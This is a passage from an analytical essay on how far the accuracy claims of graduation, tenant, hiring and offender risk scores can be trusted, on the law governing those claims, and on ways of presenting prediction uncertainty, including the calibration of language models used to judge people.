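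The test also used complete school years, whereas the score a counsellor sees in October is based on a few weeks of the current year and all of the previous one. The company's program adjusts for this by converting counts into rates and blending the two years, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of scores calculated partway through a year. The researchers also excluded students whose final outcome they did not know, including those who transferred out of the system.

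Christie and colleagues also did not compare the model with the simple rules schools have long used, such as flagging anyone who fails a course or misses 20 days. Infinite Campus' *Early Warning*, the product's help page, claims that the model predicts better than published rules of this kind. The closest comparison Christie and colleagues report is with a model restricted to academic records, which had an AUC of 0.914. Adding the rest of the data, including attendance, behaviour and changes of address, raised the AUC by 0.027.

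The 0.941 figure is therefore compatible with the evidence, given how broadly the company defined the outcome. But it is impossible to judge as a claim about forecasting graduation several years ahead.

That distinction matters in Nevada, which distributes school funding partly by GRAD score. According to WestEd's *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (2025), Nevada was the first state to use a machine learning score for this purpose, and the students who qualify can change from year to year, which makes it harder for schools to budget. The state wants to identify students at risk of not graduating with their cohort, but Infinite Campus now defines the score as the likelihood of promotion to the next grade, a different and nearer outcome.

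*Understanding the GRAD Score*, a set of slides for Nevada by Schaaf and Budijono, gives a newer AUC of 0.947 without stating an outcome, horizon, sample or benchmark. WestEd contrasts the score with eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals, a more traditional measure of need. Yet the slides list meal eligibility among the model's most predictive features. The obvious test for Nevada would be to measure how much better the full score identifies future non-graduates than meal eligibility alone does.

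### The tenant score

In a 2016 release, TransUnion called earlier evictions and unpaid rental debts "highly predictive" of future evictions. Among tenants who were later evicted, 21.7% had an earlier eviction on record, compared with 5.5% of other tenants. TransUnion's *Property managers gain greater predictive power to help further decrease future evictions* reports that about 4% of rentals end in eviction. At that rate, 40 out of 1,000 tenants would be evicted. About 9 of those 40 would have an earlier eviction on record, and so would about 53 of the other 960. So 86% of the tenants with an earlier eviction would not be evicted again, and a landlord who relied on this record would miss 31 of the 40 evictions.

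The score does better than this single fact, but its R² is still low. The release doesn't give the number of tenants in each band, which an exact calculation would need, but the band rates alone set a maximum. If every group's risk lies between 0.2% and 12.3%, the variance of those risks is at most

(average − 0.002) × (0.123 − average)

Dividing by the variance of the outcome gives an R² of at most 0.08 if 4% of tenants are evicted, and at most about 0.10 at any eviction rate. The best Fragile Families model for evictions reached 0.05, so TransUnion's figures are compatible with the evidence. If a landlord turned away everyone in the lowest band, about seven of every eight people refused would not have been evicted.

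Even these figures may be too favourable, for two reasons. The release doesn't include the date when TransUnion calculated the scores. If it calculated them after the tenancies ended, debts from the evictions could have lowered some people's scores. The data also cover only people whom a landlord had accepted, so they don't show how the score works among all applicants.

The percentage claims are impossible to judge because "16% better" could refer to the number of evictions caught, a ranking measure or something else. On an older version of a page, SmartMove, TransUnion's screening service, claimed that ResidentScore predicts eviction 15% better than a credit score. Stringfellow, in *Understanding the TransUnion ResidentScore*, a guide for users of another company's rental software, explains that the 15% applies to the lowest fifth of scores. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tenants are evicted, including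 16 of the 200 with the lowest credit scores. With a 15% improvement, the 200 tenants with the lowest ResidentScores would include about 18 who are evicted and 182 who are not.

By April 2026, SmartMove had dropped the number and claimed only that the score assesses eviction risk "better than a traditional credit score". TransUnion's *Resident Score* claims that version 4.0 predicts better than rent-to-income ratios, earlier evictions and earlier bankruptcies. In the 2016 figures, earlier evictions had an AUC of 0.58 as a predictor, so doing better than that is a modest achievement.

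### The hiring and offender scores

HireVue's correlation of 0.24 is compatible with the evidence because it is far below the reliability limit and close to what we would expect from older interview research. Equivant's claim that COMPAS meets an AUC standard of 0.70 is also compatible with the evidence.

Other hiring claims are too vague to check. Prevue HR's *AI Self-Preferencing in Hiring* describes the traits the company's tests measure as "shown to predict performance". A century of research supports that claim for many tests, but it doesn't show how well any one product works. Criteria advertises a 99.2% increase in predictive power. If that refers to a correlation with supervisors' ratings, it implies only that the starting correlation was 0.40 or less.

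None of these vendors has published a figure that contradicts the research on the limits of prediction. When a claim is detailed enough to check, either the implied accuracy is modest or the task is easier than the one a buyer probably has in mind.

### True numbers that mislead

Even without leakage, an honestly reported test can mislead buyers, for example if half the people in the test sample had the outcome being predicted. Suppose a tool catches 80% of future evictions and correctly clears 80% of other tenants. In such a sample, its accuracy is 80%, 80% of the tenants it flags are evicted, and its R² is 0.36. Among ordinary tenants, 4% of whom are evicted, its accuracy is still 80%, but only 14% of those it flags are evicted and its R² is 0.08.

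Testing on easy cases has a similar effect. An employer might check whether a vendor's test separates the best fifth of staff from the worst fifth, leaving out the middle. If the test correlates at 0.30 with performance across all staff, it will correlate at about 0.42 in this selected group. R² roughly doubles, although the test is no better at ranking the ordinary applicants the employer has to choose between.

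Evaluating a test on current staff can also make it look more accurate than it is. Experienced staff may give better answers because of what they learned on the job, so their scores partly reflect their performance instead of predicting it. The problem is worse if the vendor tunes the test on the same people it evaluates it on. With 20 personality traits and 101 employees, a regression on traits that have nothing to do with performance will produce an average R² of 0.20 on those employees, which is a correlation of about 0.45. The same formula would predict nothing about new people. Range restriction has the opposite effect, so a figure from current staff can be too high or too low.

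Buyers can also easily mistake agreement with human raters for accuracy. HireVue could truthfully advertise that the scores correlate at 0.66 with evaluators' ratings, and a hurried buyer might take that figure for the test's validity.

### Scores that change with the file format

Buyers can test whether a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, without waiting a year for outcomes. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer job seekers' personalities from a résumé or social media profile. The researchers collected profiles from job applicants and ran them through both products without the vendors' cooperation. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 between two versions of a score, a textbook minimum for tests used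 to make decisions about individuals.

| Change | Crystal | Humantic AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same résumé in another file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Same résumé with a LinkedIn address added | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

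Each range covers the personality traits the product scores. Humantic AI's figures comparing LinkedIn profiles with résumés come from the 27 participants whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn.

File format substantially affected scores only in Crystal, which gave some people different results for a PDF and a plain-text file with the same words. Humantic AI's scores were stable across formats but changed substantially when a résumé included a LinkedIn address. The researchers ran the résumés with and without the address about four months apart, so software changes could have contributed, though a one-month gap made little difference.

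The researchers also found a likely cause. When Humantic AI processed a document containing a LinkedIn address and an email address, it permanently linked the two and from then on returned the same profile for any résumé containing that email address. In one case, the email address belonged to a reference the applicant had listed. The link also worked in reverse, and the researchers changed a LinkedIn profile's personality score by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

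Some of the changes in scores over 7 to 10 months may be legitimate, because people update their profiles. Differences between the scores from a résumé and a LinkedIn profile are harder to excuse, because the vendors treat the two as interchangeable. If the two were equally good measures of the same trait, with independent errors, the correlation between their scores would equal the score's reliability. For Crystal's "dominance" score, that correlation is 0.23. If supervisor ratings have a reliability of 0.65, the score's correlation with them would be at most √(0.23 × 0.65), or about 0.39, even if dominance perfectly predicted job performance.

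By the same calculation, the file format problem lowers the limit only from 0.81 to 0.73. The problem is unfair to an applicant near a cut-off, but it reduces the score's potential validity much less than the disagreement between sources does.

Passing such an audit would not show that a score predicts anything. A score based on the number of letters in an applicant's name would be perfectly stable but useless for predicting job performance. Rhea and colleagues did not test the products' job-fit scores or compare any scores with job performance. The audit is from 2022, and both products may have changed since.

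Rewriting a résumé with a language model is a new kind of irrelevant change to test. Prevue HR, which sells tests as an alternative to screening résumés, warns that AI screening tools may give higher scores to résumés written with AI. It says that applications don't record which model, if any, an applicant used, so an ordinary discrimination audit cannot detect the effect. A stability audit could detect it by having several models rewrite the same résumés and comparing the scores.

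### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act will require accuracy statements for many of these tools. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no minimum figure, and must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

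These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and covers systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start date for such stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027 and explains that the delay was meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need. Those standards could matter a great deal, because a buyer needs more than the level and metric a provider names when it declares an AUC of 0.947. To interpret that figure, the buyer also needs the outcome, horizon, sample and base rate.

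Under the main US rules on validating hiring tests, the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an employer is expected to show that a test is valid if it screens out one race or sex at a much higher rate than another. The Guidelines set no general minimum for a test's correlation with job performance. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the opinion describes the validation process as "incomprehensible" and would presume standard practices such as aptitude tests legitimate unless someone proves otherwise.

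Federal agencies have started to act on the opinion. OPM, which manages the federal workforce, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to review that would rescind them. Employers still have a reason to validate their tests. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises that the opinion lacks the force of law and that courts can still hold employers liable for tests with unequal effects.

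New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it scores them above the median. The law does not require the auditor to check whether the scores stay the same when an applicant changes a file format, or whether they predict job performance, so a tool that chose applicants at random would do very well.

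Advertising law addresses accuracy more directly. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a complaint against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* reports that, according to the complaint, independent testing found the tool 53 percent accurate on general text. The agency alleged that the developers had trained or tuned the model only for academic writing, while Workado advertised it for a much wider range of text.

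Workado's product scored text, but a claim about a hiring or tenant score can fail in the same way if the people in the test differ from the people the buyer will assess. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making any claim about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado would need evidence even for a claim without a percentage, such as that its detector is "better" than a rival's.

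## How a decision system should represent the limits

Even with a correct accuracy figure, people easily misread a risk score by mistaking a precise rate for a predictable outcome. Suppose a school district has followed 10,000 students with the same score, and 30% of them dropped out. The district knows the dropout rate for such students to within about one percentage point, but it can't tell which of the next ten students with that score will drop out.

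### Precise averages and unpredictable people

Experts make this mistake too. In three randomised experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023), medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw charts of the same scientific findings. Each chart showed how precisely the researchers had estimated the average, how much individual outcomes varied, or both. Participants who saw only the precision of the average tended to overestimate how well the treatments worked, while those who saw both judged the results more accurately. The two groups' other impressions of the findings were no different on average, so showing the spread of outcomes does not seem to make people dismiss a result.

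Earlier experiments in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) show how the mistake arises. In one, 2,351 Americans imagined a contest to slide a boulder farthest across the ice. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, versus 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

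Some participants saw error bars for the two averages, calculated from 1,000 slides. These bars reached only about a metre either way and did not overlap. Others saw bars that covered 95% of individual slides, reached 30 metres either way and overlapped almost completely. People who saw the narrow bars offered more money for the special boulder and overestimated its chance of winning by more. In a second experiment, drawing the narrow bars on the wider scale reduced the error, but the wide bars and an animation of random individual slides each reduced it more.

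A 57% chance of winning is close to the 58% chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher HireVue score is the better performer. An employer who sees only that the correlation is statistically significant could easily make the same mistake as the people who saw the narrow bars.

Showing the spread does not always help. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, found that marking the average on a chart of the spread slightly biased people's judgements. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports an experiment in which displaying predictive uncertainty had no clear effect on the accuracy of people's conclusions. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which most teachers found it confusing when blur and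 colour were used to show that a test score was uncertain. An institution should therefore test a display on the people who will use it.

### Probabilities in place of labels

A label such as "high risk" combines an estimate of risk with a judgement about which mistakes matter most, and the reader can't separate the two. For example, in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) used records of 102,555 people who had begun probation in a large US city to forecast one of three outcomes over two years: no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or an arrest for a violent one. They set their model to treat missing a future violent arrest as about five times as bad as forecasting violence for someone who would not be arrested at all.

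In the test data, the model forecast a violent arrest for 8,914 people. Only 31% of them had one, and 42% had no arrest of any kind. The forecast was still informative, since only 9% of all probationers had a violent arrest. But a probation officer who took the label "violent" literally would be wrong about 69% of the people who received it.

Stating the 31% would prevent that misreading. It would also let a department with different priorities choose its own cut-off. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress this advantage of calibrated probabilities in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. To calibrate a score, an institution compares predicted risks with observed rates in recent cases that the model was not trained on, and then adjusts the predictions. It has to repeat the check when the population changes.

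A better risk prediction may not change what people do. Kentucky's judges could already see risk predictions before 2011, but their borderline decisions changed in response to a recommendation.

### What calibration leaves out

A calibrated score can be useless. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) points out that a model that gives everyone the base rate is calibrated by definition. A system should therefore also report its skill over a simple benchmark, across all cases and for each person. In the invented population with risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, the one-feature benchmark gives someone in the middle group a risk of 20% and the full model gives 30%, so an official can see how much the extra data changed the estimate. But whoever chooses the benchmark can make the model look good by choosing a poor one, as the prediction of teenagers' height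 showed. I know of no experiment on whether seeing a benchmark improves officials' decisions, but the comparison takes almost no effort to show.

Calibration also doesn't determine one correct probability for a person. A member of the high group has a risk of 33% compared with everyone and 60% compared with their own group. Measuring the extra fact that splits the high group in half changes the same person's risk to 90% or 30%. Each figure is a correct frequency for a group the person belongs to, but none is the person's own "true probability", because their future happens only once. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, makes the related point that people can evaluate individual predictions only on average.

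A decision system therefore has to show the comparison group beside the number. Cruz and colleagues name the population in every question they ask a language model, because the same scores generally can't be calibrated for two different populations at once. Scores can also be calibrated overall but not within groups, as in Wisconsin, where the warning system underestimated the chances of graduating more for white students than for other students. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that calibrate a score for many overlapping groups, but these methods often need more data than an institution has.

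A system can show that a prediction describes a group by stating a frequency, such as "Of 100 past prisoners with the same record, 30 had a new conviction." Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman cite research suggesting that people often judge risks better when they read "1 out of 10" instead of "10%". A frequency also shows that similar people had different outcomes. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) report in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that, in a census data set for predicting income, 95% of people had the same recorded features as at least one person with a high income and at least one with a low income.

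A frequency can mislead if it comes from few cases or if the people counted as "similar" have little in common. If 3 of 10 similar people had the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 7% to 65%. With 30 of 100, it runs from 21% to 40%. The display should give the number of cases and list the facts on which the people matched.

### Ranges from conformal prediction

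Conformal prediction replaces a single forecast with a set of possible outcomes, or a range of values, that contains the real outcome at a chosen rate. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one:

1. Train the model on some past cases and set others aside.
2. For each case set aside, calculate how surprising the real outcome was, as one minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Find the surprise value that covers the chosen share of these cases, such as 90%.
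4. For a new person, list every outcome whose surprise value is no higher than that.

Suppose an institution sets aside the 300 people in the three groups and uses their exact risks. In the middle group, "no" has a surprise value of 0.3 and "yes" has 0.7. Sorted from lowest to highest, the surprise values for all 300 real outcomes are 90 of 0.1, 70 of 0.3, 60 of 0.4, 40 of 0.6, 30 of 0.7 and 10 of 0.9. The limit is therefore 0.4 for 70% coverage, 0.6 for 80% and 0.7 for 90%.

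| Promised coverage | Low group | Middle group | High group | Sets that contain the real outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | No | No | Yes | 73% |
| 80% | No | No | Either | 87% |
| 90% | No | Either | Either | 97% |

The prediction sets grow first where outcomes are noisiest. But the coverage guarantee holds only on average. When overall coverage is 80%, the sets for the middle group contain the true outcome 70% of the time. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe such sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The guarantee also requires that new people come from the same population as the cases set aside.

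For yes-or-no outcomes, the method often returns "either", which is accurate but useless. Barber (2020) explains in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that when risks are far from both 0% and 100%, "either" may be the only answer that achieves the promised coverage, even for someone who knows every risk exactly. The answers were not much more useful in the probation data, which had three possible outcomes. Kuchibhotla and Berk show the sets for four randomly chosen people at 95% coverage. Two contained all three outcomes, and the other two contained two.

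Barber also showed that a guaranteed range for the risk itself can be too wide to be useful if the institution makes no assumptions about how risk depends on a person's features. If everyone's risk were 50%, a range with 90% coverage would have to be at least 90 percentage points wide on average, however many cases the institution had. This result applies when no two people have exactly the same features, as is likely with thousands of survey answers. When many people share the same few facts, an institution can estimate their risk by counting outcomes among them.

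Ranges are more useful for outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose an applicant scores at the 90th percentile on a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, and scores and performance follow bell curves. Then 80% of such applicants would perform between about the 27th and 96th percentiles. An employer who sees that range is unlikely to treat the applicant as a sure success.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets with fixed-size lists of likely answers. People were more accurate with the conformal sets in all three tasks, though sets did not always make them faster than working without help. However, a set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that sets are the best guide for people who want to limit worst-case damage, but not every institution has that aim. For most yes-or-no decisions about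 people, a calibrated probability is more informative than a set.

### Declining to predict

A system can also decline to give a score, which makes most sense when the training data contain few people like the person being scored. Jain and colleagues use a version of conformal prediction to find such people. Declining because a risk is close to the cut-off is different, since the model may have estimated that risk well.

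Abstaining makes a system look more accurate. With a 50% cut-off, the exact model for the three groups predicts correctly for 73% of people. If it declines to predict for the high group, it is correct for 80% of the rest. If it also declines for the middle group, its accuracy rises to 90%, but it predicts for only a third of people and always predicts "no". A vendor that lets its system abstain should report the share of people who received a prediction, and whether some groups received predictions less often.

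Someone still has to decide about the people the system does not score. Abstaining helps if it leads to new information, such as a conversation with the student or a warden's account of a prisoner's progress. Without new information, the decision depends on human judgement, which in many bail cases was worse than the algorithm. The default also matters, because a parole system that treated "no score" as "no hearing" would penalise prisoners for having unusual records.

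### Showing where equally good models disagree

A system can also show whether a person's result depends on an arbitrary choice of model. In Catalonia, for example, an official could see how many of the 78 similarly accurate points systems put a person above the cut-off.

An institution can run a similar check by retraining its model on random parts of its data. Jain and colleagues did this with Swiss records from 2003, predicting who would be unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of each type of model, each on half the training data, and compared which people each version placed in the top quarter of predicted risk. The versions disagreed on 7% of people for logistic regression, 15% for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and 39% for single decision trees.

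This check mainly detects learning error. Models that lack the same features can all agree and all be wrong. The logistic regressions agreed on 93% of people, but roughly 37% of those whom a single model put in the top quarter found work within a year. An official who treated agreement between models as certainty would make the same mistake as the people who saw the narrow error bars.

### Near-ties, bands and lotteries

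A ranking puts one candidate above another even when their scores barely differ, as can happen with finalists after interviews. If there are ten places, the candidate ranked eleventh doesn't get one, even with a score very close to the tenth candidate's.

A band treats everyone within some margin as equal, and the institution then chooses among them in another way. This avoids false precision inside the band but not at its edges, where nearly identical people still get different results, as students did in Wisconsin. A wide band also discards real information.

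Jain and colleagues argue for allocating scarce goods by lottery when predictions are uncertain. They build on the philosopher John Broome's theory that people can have a claim to a good because of need, merit or desert. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%. Always giving it to the first patient leaves the second with no chance of getting it, although their claims are almost equal. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim would give them a 51% and a 49% chance of getting the kidney.

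The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, the patient with the 1% chance would occasionally win. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically, the weakest are left out, and chance decides only among those near the cut-off.

They tested this on the Swiss data, with enough places for a quarter of the unemployed. When the places went to the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen were unemployed for at least a year, averaged over three types of model. The partial lottery gave places to the top eighth automatically and allocated the rest by lottery among the next quarter of people, which lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points.

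A partial lottery would also reduce performance only slightly in hiring. Suppose an employer that would have hired the top tenth of applicants on a structured interview instead hired the top twentieth and drew its other hires at random from the next tenth. The gain in average performance would fall from 0.74 standard deviations to about 0.71. Filling every place by lottery from the top fifth would lower the gain to 0.59.

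Lotteries matter more when many institutions use the same score. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use HireVue. If four employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants on the same score, all four would reject the same three quarters. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected everywhere fell by more than 20% under a partial lottery that lowered expected success by 2%. A lottery also lets an institution observe outcomes for some people it would otherwise have rejected, which helps with range restriction.

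One objection to a lottery is that it gives some places to people with a weaker predicted need or ability. Jain and colleagues reply that this loss may not be real, because the predictions are uncertain, but their results only partly support that. When they limited the lottery to people about whom the retrained random forests disagreed, the share of correct choices fell by just 0.2 percentage points. With single decision trees, however, a lottery near the cut-off lowered it by 4 points.

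Nobody can measure the strength of a claim. Others raise this as an objection to weighted lotteries, but it applies to strict rankings too. A more serious problem is that the lottery's weights come from the same predictions as the ranking. If a score understates one group's claims, a weighted lottery reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

Jain and colleagues do not recommend lotteries for criminal justice, because each defendant is entitled to a judgement on their own case and is not competing with others. A lottery would therefore not be an appropriate remedy for a prisoner whose score blocks a parole hearing.

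### Language models that judge people

Employers and agencies can now ask a language model to assess a person without training a model of their own. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on US census records. The main task was to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given ten facts such as age, education and occupation. This question is about the present rather than the future, but the facts still leave the answer uncertain.

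The researchers obtained risk scores in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers. In the other, they asked the model to state a probability as a number. The next table gives approximate R² values for three models tuned to follow instructions, calculated from the published squared errors and a base rate of 37%, the share of people who earned more than $50,000.

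| Model | AUC, multiple choice | R², multiple choice | AUC, stated number | R², stated number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, trained on 1.5 million people | 0.79 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Boosted trees, trained on 1.5 million people | 0.90 | 0.44 | – | – |

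The language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, without any training on the task. But in the multiple-choice version, two of the three had a larger squared error than guessing 37% for everyone. Instruction tuning had pushed their answers towards 0% or 100%, however uncertain the outcome was. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by an average of 7 percentage points before tuning and overconfident by 22 afterwards. Asking the tuned models to state a probability as a number improved calibration for most of them but slightly lowered AUC.

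Some models were also calibrated differently for different groups. In the worst case, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 percentage points lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most of the other models did not have such large gaps.

These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. Newer models do well on questions with one right answer. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90% of the answers that models gave with high confidence were correct. That is weak evidence about judging people, because exam questions have knowable answers. A model should become more confident as it gets better at exams, but the best possible forecast for a person in the middle group remains 30%, however capable the model is.

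Overconfidence also depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it varied between sets of questions and increased with difficulty in a set that had four difficulty levels.

Predictions about people can be badly overconfident. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 with more context. They correlated with the real results at only 0.03 and 0.10, respectively. The model's consistency was not a sign of accuracy, since its answers correlated with one another at about 0.77 when the researchers repeated the question.

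*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well language models predict what a person will "like" next from their earlier online behaviour. The paper warns that, without recalibration, people may trust predictions that are confident but wrong. It recommends reporting calibration as well as accuracy. It also recommends comparing both off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models with a simple baseline, because language models may still suit the task even if they do poorly without training on it.

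*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that even poorly calibrated scores often helped to separate more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, mainly on tasks where the model already ranked people well. An institution could use such scores to decide when to abstain, after checking them on its own past cases.

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its reliability. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong, as were 39% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A system that shows officials a fluent written assessment of an applicant therefore risks giving them false confidence. It would be safer to ask the model for a number, recalibrate that number on past cases, and show it beside the prediction of a simple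 regression on the same facts.

### A specimen statement

The EU's AI Act will eventually require providers to declare an accuracy level and metric, but an official deciding about one person needs more information. The statement below is for an invented member of the middle group, and the outcome is a new conviction within two years. Its ceiling is exact because the example specifies the true risks. A real institution would have to report its best held-out score as a lower bound on the ceiling, along with the size and date of the test sample. It should also check that staff understand the statement, for example by asking how many of 100 such people they expect to have a new conviction.

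> This score estimates the chance of a new conviction within two years of release, using only facts in the criminal record on the day of release. Of 100 past prisoners with the same recorded facts, 30 had a new conviction, compared with 100 of all 300 prisoners in the comparison group. A simple rule based only on whether the person has a long criminal record puts this person's risk at 20%. Across all prisoners, the full score has an R² of 0.19 and the simple rule 0.16. With a 50% cut-off, each classifies 73% of people correctly, while predicting "no new conviction" for everyone is correct for 67%. No method can achieve an R² above 0.19 with these facts and this time horizon, though other facts might raise that limit. The score does not show whether this person will have a new conviction, or whether treatment or supervision would lower the risk. It leaves out health, family support and courses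 completed in prison, and it predicts convictions, which are not the same as crimes. It also does not settle what level of risk justifies refusing release, which is a value judgement.
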